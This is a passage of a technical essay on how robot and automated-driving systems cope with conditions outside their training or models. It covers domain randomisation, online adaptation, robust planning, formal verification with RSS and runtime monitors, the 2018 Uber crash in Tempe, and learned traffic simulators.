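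*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) found that performance in new places follows roughly a power law in the number of training environments, so each doubling shrinks the gap to a perfect score by about the same factor. Training on 32 environments, with one object and 50 demonstrations in each, gave about 90% success with new objects in new environments. Varying the environments and objects mattered more than repeating demonstrations, as the memorisation account predicts, because replaying one motion no longer fits the data once the cup stands in 32 different places.

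The clearest comparison comes from Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026), on a home robot that folds laundry. The company gave the same fine-tuning to models with different amounts of pretraining on recordings of people, then ran 50 trials in familiar surroundings and 50 in unfamiliar ones:

| Share of pretraining data | Familiar surroundings | Unfamiliar surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96% | 14% |
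| 12% | 100% | 90% |
| 50% | 100% | 96% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without pretraining, the model shows the same collapse seen on LIBERO, and broad experience prevents it. Fifty successes in 50 trials could still reflect a true success rate as low as 94%, but the finished model also folded 778 of 785 garments in unseen homes. Sunday says this result covers shirts, trousers and similar garments, but not socks, underwear or accessories.

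Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, tested its Helix 2.5 model on three chores in 30 unfamiliar homes and gave no credit for partly finished work. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that pretraining on recordings of human behaviour raised success from 9% to 56%. The gain is as striking as Sunday's, but the model still failed 44% of the time, far above a 1% failure rate.

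General-purpose models offer another way to deal with narrow robot data. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 simulated trials on ten tasks from RoboLab, while π0.5 succeeded in 18, according to *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026). None of the policies had training data for those tasks. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) found that Astra also beat the best public robot policy on average on the RoboDojo benchmark, but its success rate was only 22.5%. Astra pushed a T-shaped block into place in 60% of trials, a task on which no public policy exceeded 1%, but scored zero on another task that one public policy completed 90% of the time.

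Working in a new room is also a different problem from learning a new skill. In Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the company's newer model folded shirts with a pair of industrial arms for which it had no folding data. It did so as successfully as experienced human operators using those arms to fold shirts for the first time. When asked to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, it completed part of the task after some false starts, and needed spoken step-by-step coaching to do it properly.

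### Training over a range of conditions

Domain randomisation applies the lesson of the 32 environments to a simulator, where variety is cheap. The designer chooses a probability distribution p(e) over the physical parameters, draws new values for each simulated run, and trains the policy to maximise its average score:

maximise over π: E_{e∼p}[J(π, e)],

where J(π, e) is the policy's total reward when the parameters are e. The hope is that the real machine will look like one more draw from p. The method is standard for legged robots. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a balance and movement controller trained in more than 200,000 parallel simulated environments with extensive randomisation, then transferred directly to real robots.

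The policy with the best average reward can still fail every time in a rare condition, as the braking example shows. Suppose a car detects objects at 60 m, takes half a second to react and must choose one speed for all roads. It can stop in time from 27.0 m/s if the friction coefficient μ is 0.8, but only from 17.4 m/s if μ is 0.3. Suppose also that 5% of the simulated roads are slippery, every road has an object on it, and the reward is the speed minus a penalty C for a crash. The average reward is 27.0 − 0.05C for driving fast and 17.4 for driving slowly, so the slow policy is better only if C exceeds 192. With a penalty of 100, training finds the fast policy, which crashes on every slippery road. If the designer raises the penalty enough or simulates enough slippery roads, training will choose the slow policy, but the car will then drive at 17.4 m/s on dry roads too.

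Outside the range, the training offers no protection. On ice with μ = 0.1, the slow car needs about 163 m to stop.

Training scenes can also be randomised, but this does not always suffice. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful demonstrations from varied scenes. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% under camera changes, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% under new starting poses. Newer policies can handle new starting poses. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96.2% success for a policy that puts more weight on the errors that matter most for the robot's actions, though large rearrangements of the scene remained difficult. The choice of variation also matters. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on scenes with several simultaneous changes and gained 31.8 points on new scenes with the same combination of changes. Fine-tuning on LIBERO-Plus data, which changes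 one thing at a time, gained only 10.9 points, despite using more demonstrations.

### Working out the hidden parameters from recent motion

A policy that knew the friction could drive fast on dry roads and slowly on snow. Online adaptation tries to infer such parameters while the machine moves. The best-known example for walking robots is rapid motor adaptation, or RMA, which Ashish Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2021. It has two training stages, both in simulation:

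1. An encoder compresses the true parameters e (friction, load, motor strength and so on) into a short vector z. The policy learns to walk with z as an extra input.
2. A second network receives only the last half second of the robot's states and actions, and learns to output an estimate ẑ that minimises ‖ẑ − z‖².

On the real robot e is unknown, so the policy uses the estimate ẑ. If a leg sinks further than the commands should have moved it, ẑ changes and the gait adjusts within a fraction of a second. The weights stay fixed, which avoids the runaway errors that can occur when a network retrains itself on unlabelled images.

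Neural-Fly, which Michael O'Connell, Guanya Shi and colleagues published in 2022, adapts a drone to wind. It models the unexplained force on the drone as

F ≈ c₁φ₁(x) + c₂φ₂(x) + … + c_kφ_k(x).

The functions φ describe how the force varies with the drone's motion x, and come from a network trained beforehand on 12 minutes of flight data. Only the coefficients c depend on the wind. During flight, the controller compares the predicted force with the force estimated from its sensor readings and adjusts the coefficients to reduce the difference. The training flights included winds of up to 6.1 m/s, yet the drone flew accurately in winds of up to 12.1 m/s. So adaptation can work in conditions outside the training data, as long as they involve a stronger or different mix of effects the functions already describe. A force with a different form, such as one from a load swinging on a cable, may not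 match any combination of the functions.

Recent motion must also reveal how much grip the road provides. On snow with μ = 0.3, the tyres can decelerate the car by at most 2.9 m/s². Gentle braking at 2 m/s² produces nearly the same response there as on dry asphalt, so half a second of such data reveals little about the grip. Full braking does reveal it, but a car that is already braking fully needed to know earlier. A cautious system could brake briefly from time to time to test the grip, or use other evidence, such as air temperature or reports from other cars. If neither past motion nor other sensors distinguish snow from asphalt, the policy must again choose one speed for both.

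### Planning for the worst case

Robust decision processes drop the average and protect against the least favourable conditions in a stated set. In an ordinary decision process, a model p gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, developed the robust version in 2005. It replaces p with a set of possible models P(s, a), and the value of a state becomes

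V(s) = max_a min_{p∈P(s,a)} Σ_{s′} p(s′)[r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

Here r is the reward, and γ, a number slightly below one, gives later rewards less weight. The policy compares actions by their value under the worst model in the set and chooses the action for which that value is highest. If the true model is in the set, the policy's average discounted return will be at least V.

For the car that detects objects at 60 m, with a crash treated as unacceptable, the calculation reduces to the highest speed that is safe at the lowest friction in the set:

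| Lowest friction in the set | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| 0.8 (dry asphalt) | 27.0 m/s (97 km/h) |
| 0.3 (packed snow) | 17.4 m/s (63 km/h) |
| 0.1 (ice) | 10.4 m/s (37 km/h) |

Widening the set of road surfaces a car must handle from dry asphalt to include ice cuts its speed by more than 60% on every road, regardless of the actual grip. If an engineer adds every conceivable hazard, the car barely moves, which creates risks in fast traffic.

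The usual form of the method is even more cautious because, to keep the calculation manageable, it lets the opponent choose a new model at every step, independently of earlier ones. A car that has just braked well for 20 m must still plan for ice on the next metre. Requiring one unknown friction value for the whole road would be more realistic, but finding the best policy with such linked choices is computationally intractable in general. Some methods combine the two ideas by narrowing the set of models as recent motion rules out parts of it. This lets the car drive faster but makes it depend on the estimate.

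Even the most cautious set covers only the parameters the designer included. The limit of 17.4 m/s is safe for any friction down to 0.3 only if the brakes respond within half a second. If worn brakes take a full second, the car needs 69 m instead of 60 m to stop and hits the object, even though the friction is still within the permitted range.

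## Why the environment cannot be written down in full as a formal model

If worn brakes make a car unsafe, an engineer can add brake delay to the list of uncertain parameters and recalculate the safe speed. But the list may still omit a trailer or a downhill slope. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system behaves correctly, requires engineers to write down their assumptions. This makes it easier to see why the list stays incomplete.

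### What a proof covers

Verification needs three inputs, as Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry explain in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2017): a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and a property Φ that should hold. The question is whether every possible run of S together with E satisfies Φ, written

S ∥ E ⊨ Φ.

For a car, S might be the braking controller, E the rules for how the car ahead may move, and Φ the requirement that the distance between the two cars stays above zero. If S does not satisfy Φ in E, the verifier usually returns a counterexample, here a run that ends in a crash.

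The environment model E is a set of behaviours. A proof covers all of them, however rare, which testing cannot do, but it implies nothing about behaviour outside E. If E contains no reversing cars, the proof is the same whether the controller handles a reversing car well or drives straight into it.

This limit mattered little in the early successes of verification, such as checking device drivers, the programs that connect a computer to its hardware. A driver exchanges a fixed set of signals with its surroundings, so engineers can list every signal it could receive, even if they don't know which ones it will receive. They then use an over-approximation, an environment model that allows every real behaviour and some that never occur, so a proof that holds for the model also holds for the real environment.

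### Models that allow too much or too little

Seshia and colleagues argue that this approach fails for a car in rush-hour traffic, where it may be impossible even to name all the variables. They include a cyclist's position and speed, but also whether the cyclist has looked over their shoulder and whether there is oil on the next bend. The car also lacks the driver program's clean interface, because cameras and lidar capture only part of the street, with errors. E therefore has to describe both the street and how it produces sensor readings.

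In *Introspective Environment Modeling* (2019), Seshia separates three kinds of uncertainty. An engineer may know the equations but not the value of a parameter in them, such as the friction of the road. Measurements can often narrow down that value, as they did for wind in Neural-Fly. An engineer may also know the variables but not how they will change, such as the position of a car whose driver's next action is unknown. Or the engineer may not know which variables exist.

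Human behaviour is hard to model even when the variables are known. Engineers can let a simulated driver do anything, assign probabilities to the driver's choices, or learn the driver's goals from recordings. Seshia and colleagues point out that the recordings and the designer's choice of features limit how good the learned goals can be.

Suppose an engineer makes the cautious assumption that other drivers may do anything their cars physically can. Two cars, each 1.8 m wide, travel side by side in the middle of 3.5 m lanes, so they are 1.7 m apart. If the other car swerves with a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s², it closes that gap in 0.92 seconds. An automated car that needs half a second to respond then has 0.42 seconds left, in which full braking moves it back only 0.7 m relative to the other car. No controller can avoid this crash, so verification fails for every controller, good or bad.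 Seshia and colleagues expect such false alarms to make verification useless in practice.

The engineer can remove the alarm by adding a rule to the environment model E that drivers never swerve without warning. The proof may then succeed, but it no longer covers the drivers who do. Adding detail to the model changes the balance between false alarms and missed hazards but eliminates neither.

A similar problem arises when software designs the controller automatically. Some specifications assume so little about the environment that no system could meet them. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) presents a method for computing extra assumptions that make the task possible. These assumptions describe what would have to be true of the environment, but mathematics cannot establish whether real drivers behave that way.

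### The qualification problem

Nobody can list all the conditions under which an action succeeds. John McCarthy described this as the qualification problem in *Circumscription*. Crossing a river in a rowboat, for example, requires unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other. However long the list of conditions is, someone can think of another. McCarthy imagined a puzzle-solver who objects that the boat might leak and, once told that it doesn't, that a sea monster might swallow it.

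People deal with this by assuming that nothing will go wrong unless they have a reason to think it will. McCarthy's circumscription turns this habit into a formal rule, under which the only obstacles are those whose existence follows from the known facts. Adding a fact can invalidate a conclusion reached this way, which never happens in ordinary mathematical proof. For example, "the boat can cross" follows from the description of the boat, but no longer follows once the description mentions a leak.

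Verification combines the two kinds of reasoning. The engineer derives Φ from S and E by ordinary proof, which is permanent, but can only conjecture that E includes everything relevant about the street. A single new fact can overturn that conjecture.

McCarthy argued that assigning probabilities does not solve the problem of very unlikely events, such as a sea monster, because people settle on the normal interpretation before they consider such events. These events are therefore usually not among the outcomes to which anyone assigns probabilities. For example, an engineer can give an overturned lorry a probability of one in a million only after thinking of overturned lorries.

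### A following distance that comes with a proof

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a formal model built specifically for traffic. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, introduced it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS expresses five common-sense rules mathematically. Drivers should not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly or insist on right of way. They should take care where visibility is poor, and they must avoid any crash they can avoid without causing another.

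The rule about the car in front gives a minimum distance. Let v_r and v_f be the speeds of the rear and front cars. In the worst case, the front car brakes at b_max. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, during which it may even speed up at a rate a, and then brakes at b_min or harder. The minimum gap is the distance the rear car covers minus the distance the front car covers:

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max),

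or zero if the result is negative. For two cars at 25 m/s with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², this is

12.5 + 0.25 + 84.5 − 39.06 ≈ 58.2 m.

The proof that the rear car never hits the front one works by induction. While the gap exceeds d_min, there is no crash, because a crash requires a gap of zero. When the gap falls to d_min, the rear car has ρ seconds to respond and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The formula guarantees that no crash happens in that period. A stopped car may not move off until the gap is safe. The argument then repeats, so it holds for a journey of any length. With several cars nearby, the controller calculates the highest safe acceleration for each one and uses the lowest of these values.

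*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalised RSS in KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems combining software decisions with continuous motion. The paper proved that cars following the RSS rules do not collide along the direction of travel.

The guarantee depends on b_max, which the rear car cannot measure. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that if the front car brakes harder than b_max, the proof fails and a crash is possible. Raising b_max covers more real behaviour but lengthens the minimum gap, so each car takes up more road. The last column of the table assumes that every car is 5 m long and keeps exactly the minimum gap.

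| Hardest braking assumed for the front car | Minimum gap at 25 m/s | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 45 m | 1,790 |
| 8 m/s² | 58 m | 1,420 |
| 10 m/s² | 66 m | 1,270 |
| Stops dead | 97 m | 880 |

The last row removes the front car's braking distance from the formula, which leaves 97.25 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that this amounts to treating every car ahead as stationary, and that traffic could not flow normally under that assumption.

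Suppose the front car is 60 m ahead, a safe distance under RSS, and hits an overturned lorry that stops it instantly. In the worst case the rule allows, the rear car speeds up to 26 m/s before responding, brakes at 4 m/s² and hits the wreck at about 17 m/s (62 km/h). If it instead holds its speed and brakes at 8 m/s², it stops after 52 m, as in the earlier example, but it avoids the crash only because it does better than the proof requires.

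### The defence: what drivers can reasonably foresee

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) to guarantee that a car will never cause a crash, rather than that it will never be in one. A car with others on all sides can do nothing if one of them steers into it, and they argue that the only way to rule out such situations is to stay in the car park. Their guarantee is based on the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. A driver who prepared for everything others might do could not drive at all, so drivers make reasonable assumptions about the worst that others will do. If every road user kept to those assumptions and responded as the rules require, there would be no crashes.

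The argument is sound as a way of assigning responsibility, and its assumptions can be inspected, unlike those of a learned policy. It is weaker as an argument about harm, because passengers who hit the wreck at 62 km/h suffer the same injuries whoever was at fault. The line between foreseeable and unforeseeable events is also debatable. Cars sometimes hit overturned lorries, so a driver can foresee such a crash in general, even though the rule excludes it.

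Some ordinary behaviour breaks the rule too. In the recordings that Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou studied, drivers who cut in ahead of a Waymo car left a median gap of 7.58 m. With the same parameters, the formula requires 14 m between two cars travelling at only 10 m/s. Under RSS, a reckless driver would be responsible for cutting in, but the automated car still has to deal with the short gap.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the parameters. The engineering association IEEE took up part of the task with IEEE 2846, a standard published in April 2022. For a set of traffic scenarios, it defines the minimum assumptions about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour that developers must consider in their safety models. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) illustrates the problem with the question of whether a driver would expect a pedestrian beside the road to jump sideways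 into the traffic at any moment. A car that allowed for this would have to drive very slowly whenever it passed people on the pavement.

The standard gives developers a common minimum list of assumptions, but according to IEEE's working group, it does not cover errors in perception and prediction or guarantee the safety of the overall system. A car can therefore satisfy the standard and still fail to detect a pedestrian. A later document, IEEE 3321-2024, describes how developers can choose and validate values for the assumptions.

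### Adding probabilities and describing scenarios

Another way to handle an incomplete model is to use probabilities where data support them and leave the other choices open. Seshia and colleagues suggest models whose probabilities are known only within ranges, much like the sets of models in a robust decision process. Suppose, with invented figures, that a neighbouring driver makes the swerve that no controller can escape in between one and five of every million overtakings. The verifier can then report at most five such crashes per million overtakings instead of a plain "no", and the engineer can compare controllers again.

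In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer object to ignoring unlikely events. A disturbance that occurs 5% of the time will probably occur on a long drive, so they prefer to prove safety for every disturbance within stated bounds. This approach suits physical disturbances such as wind, which have plausible limits, but it is harder to apply to human drivers, because any bounds wide enough to cover what drivers actually do bring back the spurious alarms.

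Bounds on human behaviour can also come from data. Chen et al. (2019), in *Counter-Example Guided Learning of Bounds on Environment Behavior*, learned a cautious bound that contained the environment's actions with high probability. They then tried to verify the controller and, when verification failed, used the counterexamples to refine the bound. They applied this method to a lane change using recordings of real drivers. The result holds only with high probability and for drivers like those in the recordings.

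Scenario languages make it easier to write such models. Scenic, which Seshia presents in *RV21 Tutorial VerifAI Scenic*, is a programming language for describing probability distributions over scenes and scenarios. An engineer describes what counts as a badly parked car, for example, and the software generates many examples. Torfah, Junges and colleagues describe VerifAI, an open-source toolkit that searches simulated scenarios for ones in which the system violates its specification. Finding such a scenario reveals a real weakness in the simulated system, but failing to find one does not prove that the system meets its specification. A Scenic program also describes only what its author thought to include. Traffic models learned from recordings require less work by hand, but they are also incomplete.

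### Deriving the assumptions from the system

In Seshia's introspective environment modelling, the engineer analyses the system to find out what it needs from the environment, rather than trying to describe the whole environment. This analysis produces an assumption Ψ such that the system satisfies its specification whenever Ψ holds. Ψ should be as weak as possible, so that it excludes few environments. The car must also be able to check Ψ efficiently while driving and detect any violation early enough to react.

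Seshia illustrates this with an automated car travelling at 20 m/s past a line of slow cars in the next lane. The example assumes a perfect lidar that covers the whole scene and a braking distance of 40 m. The lanes are 3 m wide and the cars 2 m, so 1 m separates the automated car from the line. Any slow car might pull out. The derived assumption is that the nearest car, A, moves sideways at less than 1 m/s and the next one, B, at less than 0.5 m/s. The other three cars are beyond the braking distance, so their sideways speed doesn't matter. The automated car checks these conditions every few milliseconds and switches to a more cautious mode if either fails.

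The assumption is far smaller than a model of human lane changing because it leaves out why drivers pull out and how often. But Seshia says deriving it by hand is tedious, and it is also easy to get wrong. The paper gives the stopping time as 2 seconds, but even braking from 20 m/s over 40 m takes 4 seconds. If the automated car brakes instead of driving past, car B has twice as long to drift into its path.

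An algorithm can do the derivation in simple cases. Seshia's second example divides a road into numbered squares. Car A must keep car B in view, and car C may move between them. The method has four steps:

1. Check whether any controller could satisfy the specification whatever the other cars do. If so, no assumption is needed.
2. If not, build a graph of all the ways in which the other cars can force a failure.
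3. Find the least costly set of moves that, if the other cars never made them, would cut every route from the start to a failure. Consider only moves that come at least T steps before the failure.
4. Turn each of those moves into an assumption of the form "if the cars are in these squares now, they will not be in those squares next".

With T = 1, the algorithm produced three forbidden moves. If one of them occurs, car A hands control to its human driver at least one step before it could lose sight of car B. Whether that is enough time depends on how long a step lasts. Seshia acknowledges that the graph becomes too large for realistic problems, that the road has to divide sensibly into squares, and that the sensor model is highly simplified.

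Later work has extended the idea. *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (2021) learned assumptions for an industrial control model that were close enough to the engineers' own to be useful. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) examined a system with a neural network for perception, and generated the weakest assumption about the network's outputs under which the rest of the system was safe. Proving that the network always meets this assumption was infeasible, because the network is too complex and nobody can model the camera and its random surroundings precisely enough. The method therefore checks the network's outputs against the assumption during operation.

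### Checking whether reality fits a verified model

André Platzer's research group starts from a complete proof and then uses a monitor to check, during operation, whether the real machine still behaves like the model in the proof. Mitsch and Platzer (2018) explain in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* that ordinary software can stop when it detects an error, but a car cannot undo a collision once it detects one. The monitor therefore has to react while a safe response is still available.

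The group's tool, ModelPlex, produces two kinds of check from a verified model. A control monitor tests whether the proof covers a proposed command. A model monitor tests whether any run of the model could lead from one measurement to the next. Suppose the model assumes a dry road and allows the actual deceleration to differ from the command by up to 1 m/s². A command to brake at 6 m/s² for a tenth of a second should then reduce the speed by 0.5 to 0.7 m/s. On packed snow, where the car can decelerate at only 2.9 m/s², the speed falls by 0.29 m/s. No run of the model produces so small a drop, so the monitor raises an alarm.

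The check on commands lets the system replace a bad command before it reaches the brakes, and Mitsch and Platzer prove that this preserves safety. The check on the car's motion detects a deviation from the model only after it has begun. Their proof of recovery assumes that the fallback acts from the start of the deviation and that the car's motion fits the model again. On snow, the motion still doesn't fit, and the car is already braking with less grip than the fallback may need.

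Sensor error complicates the comparison. Mitsch and Platzer assume that each reading lies within a known distance Δ of the true value. If the monitor checks only pairs of readings, small deviations can add up without any single pair appearing wrong. After n steps, the true value may differ from the model's prediction by as much as 2Δ(n + 1). For a speed sensor accurate to 0.1 m/s, that is about 20 m/s after 100 steps. A monitor that carries forward the range of possible true values detects this drift much earlier. Mitsch and Platzer generated monitors for models of aircraft, a water tank, trains, road traffic and a ground robot, but did not simulate the last two.

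### A verified model meets a simulator

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) tested this approach in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*. They proved that a car in a single lane never hits the car ahead, however long the trip, if its controller meets a condition much like the RSS distance. They then trained a neural network to brake, coast or accelerate on a motorway in a widely used driving simulator.

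The simulated cars rarely braked hard, so the network never learned to allow for it. When the researchers made the front car perform an emergency stop and limited the network's car to its weakest guaranteed braking, the network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs. It crashed in none when either of two monitors blocked commands the proof did not permit. All the runs started from states in which a crash was avoidable.

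Prebet and colleagues also trained a second network on traffic that included frequent emergency stops. It had no crashes in 1,000 test runs with a braking car ahead. But a proof-based verifier found 11,059 regions of possible inputs in which the network could choose an unsafe action, and simulations started from those regions produced 4,852 crashes in the simulator's ordinary traffic.

The verified model and the simulator did not match, however. By default, the simulator's "brake" command lowered the car's target speed, so a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would speed up to 15 m/s. Some crashes occurred even when the car braked as the proof required, but these disappeared when the simulator used shorter time steps. The full model monitor would have detected so many mismatches that it would have switched off one of the two protections in most situations. The researchers therefore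 relaxed it to check mainly whether the car was still in a state from which the proof guaranteed a safe response.

That compromise was sensible in a simulator, where the researchers could trace each mismatch to its cause. It also shows that a strict check would probably flag mismatches constantly on a real road, where conditions always depart slightly from any simple model. Fulton and Platzer explain that when the model no longer fits, the protection lets the learning controller take any action, because the proof no longer establishes which actions are safe. A refined version rewards the controller for returning to conditions that the model describes. In experiments the controller returned quickly, but the method doesn't guarantee that it will.

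### How far the methods had come by 2026

Running the checks is no longer the main obstacle. *SENTIL* (2026) evaluated 60 safety specifications on an automated car during two hours on public roads, using a Raspberry Pi, a small and cheap computer, in the boot. It completed 612,000 rounds of checks, about 85 per second. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) combines proof and monitoring for a controller in Autoware, an open-source driving system. Working with real vehicles and software is a clear advance on working with numbered squares.

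But engineers still have to decide what to check. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) reports that researchers have built rule checkers whose logic has been proven correct, but that simpler monitors, such as ones that brake when a distance or speed limit is crossed, are standard in practice. The published demonstrations cover single controllers, restricted manoeuvres or handwritten lists of rules. Deriving all the assumptions that a complete car needs in city traffic remains a research goal.

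### Why a car cannot monitor what it does not sense

Even with unlimited computing power, a monitor could not detect a hazard that leaves no trace in the data available to the car. In Seshia's definition, the assumption Ψ depends only on the system's own state, its sensor readings and its outputs, since the car has nothing else to check. Suppose two roads produce the same readings, but on one an overturned lorry lies hidden beyond the car ahead, while on the other the lane is clear. Any monitor must give the same answer on both roads, so the choice between missed hazards and false alarms returns during operation. If the monitor reports that all is well, it misses the lorry, but if it raises an alarm, it also does so on the clear road and behind every other vehicle that blocks the view.

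Seshia's lidar example avoids this problem by assuming that the sensor detects everything in the scene. The specification covers only detected objects, so it protects the car from all objects only if the sensor detects them all. Mitsch and Platzer avoid the problem similarly, by assuming that every reading is close to the truth. A detector that overlooks a stopped car violates both assumptions, but none of its readings reveal the violation. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) likewise notes that not every verified property can be monitored directly during operation.

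A car can detect the effects of some variables it doesn't measure, such as friction under hard braking, but it has no sign of the hidden lorry until the car ahead hits it. A monitor for RSS would then correctly detect that the front car had slowed faster than 8 m/s², but a car following at 58 m might no longer have room to stop. The following car could instead keep 97 m from every vehicle, or receive a radio warning from a car that can see the lorry. Such a warning would let the following car check for the lorry, but engineers will provide one only for hazards they have already thought of.

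## What simulators and learned traffic models leave out

When engineers cannot list everything other road users might do, they can record real traffic and fit models to the recordings. Some of these models run on board the car and predict where other road users will go. In virtual tests, other models control simulated road users that react to the car's software, and a world model generates the camera images or lidar readings that the software receives. Any of these models can leave out behaviour that occurs on real roads, and a good average score can hide the omission.

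### The 2018 crash in Tempe

Earlier prediction software relied heavily on assumptions engineers chose by hand. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted for automated driving killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a lit, dry road in Tempe, Arizona, about 116 m from the nearest crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software did.

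The software classified each object and gave it a goal typical of its class. For a vehicle in a lane, the goal was usually to continue along that lane. The software then predicted the object's path from this goal and its earlier positions. It gave no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could still predict from their observed speed that they would cross, as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians. It treated objects in the class "other" as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software ignored its earlier positions and so lost the evidence that it was moving.

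| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
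| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

At 3.9 seconds before the crash, the SUV was 74 m from the point of impact and travelling at 20 m/s. It could have stopped in about 42 m, even with the software's limits on braking (7 m/s²) and on how quickly braking could build up (5 m/s³). By 1.2 seconds before the crash, it could no longer stop within those limits. The software then held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because of false alarms, before it sounded an alert and started to slow the car gently. The SUV hit Herzberg at about 39 mph (63 km/h).

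The Uber test car's sensors detected the woman more than five seconds before the crash, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, the software was not designed to account for jaywalking pedestrians. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and people on foot were not unusual there. A one-day count after the crash found 66 pedestrians on that stretch, though a concert nearby probably raised the number.

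The crash had other causes besides the prediction model. The operator, whose job was to intervene, was streaming a television show, and Uber had stopped sending a second operator in each car. The Volvo's own emergency braking was switched off during automated driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and found that this system would have avoided the collision in 17 of them, but the simulation assumed ideal sensors and a constant walking speed. Uber changed its software to keep an object's history after reclassification. Fortune (2019) reported that the company told investigators the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. Both results concern a crash whose details were already known, so they are weak evidence about other behaviour that the designers had not considered.

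### Predicting several futures at once

Newer predictors learn likely paths from recordings and do not need a hand-assigned goal for each class. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes one called MTR, a transformer network that finds likely destinations for a road user and then refines the path to each. It takes a map and the recent tracks of all nearby road users, and outputs a set of paths with weights that add up to one. For a car ahead, the weights might be 0.90 for keeping its speed, 0.08 for braking gently and 0.02 for changing lane.

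A common training objective for such networks is to minimise

loss = −log Σ_k w_k·p_k(y),

where y is the path the road user took, w_k is the weight of predicted path k, and p_k is a bell-shaped probability distribution around that path. The loss is low when a path with a large weight lies close to what happened.

The usual test of a trajectory predictor is minADE, which *BehaviorGPT* (2024) defines as the lowest average displacement error among several generated trajectories. It ignores the probability assigned to each path, so a predictor can score perfectly with a correct path that it rated as very unlikely. A planner needs those probabilities because it cannot brake for every conceivable path. Forecasts made separately for each road user can also be impossible in combination, for example if two cars are both likely to enter the same gap. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation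 of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) therefore recommends joint scores that evaluate the paths of several road users together.

A predictor that can output only a few paths also tends to leave out rare behaviour. Suppose it outputs six paths, and one driver in 100,000 swerves to a position that is on average 10 m from the nearest of them. Using one path for the swerve would reduce the average error by at most 0.1 mm. Using that path to bring the forecast 1 cm closer in one ordinary scene in ten would reduce it by 1 mm, so training favours the ordinary scenes.

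### Road users that react

A forecast covers a few seconds and does not have to respond to what the automated car does next. Simulated road users do. SMART, one of the most widely copied models, treats traffic much as a language model treats text:

1. Cut every recorded track into short movements and replace each with the closest entry in a fixed vocabulary.
2. Give the network the map and everyone's movements so far, and have it output a probability for each possible next movement.
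3. Train it to give a high probability to the movement that each road user made.
4. To simulate, draw a movement for every road user, update their positions and repeat.

*Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the training loss for step 3 as

L = −Σ_t Σ_i log π(k_{i,t} | past movements, map),

where k_{i,t} is the movement of road user i at time t, and π is the probability the network gave it. Because the network trains on recorded positions but simulates from its own, small errors can build up, as they do in a driving policy. A second training stage therefore lets the model run, and trains it to choose movements that lead back towards the recorded track, much as DAgger does for a policy.

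The main test of learned traffic models, *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023), defines realism as matching the full distribution of human behaviour. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents*, a model receives one second of recorded tracks and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds. Software then builds histograms of speed, distance to other objects, collisions and other features from the 32 versions, and calculates how likely the real recording is under each histogram. The final score is a weighted average of these likelihoods. It leaves out road users who enter the scene after the simulation starts, such as a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van.

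Leading scores are now very close together. The 2025 results in *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation* range from 0.7814 for SMART to 0.7858 for SMART-R1, a version trained partly to raise the score. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) measured 0.653 for SUMO, a simulator with hand-written driving rules, under the slightly different 2024 scoring. Waymo held no formal challenge in 2026, but the leaderboards remain open, according to its *Challenges* page.

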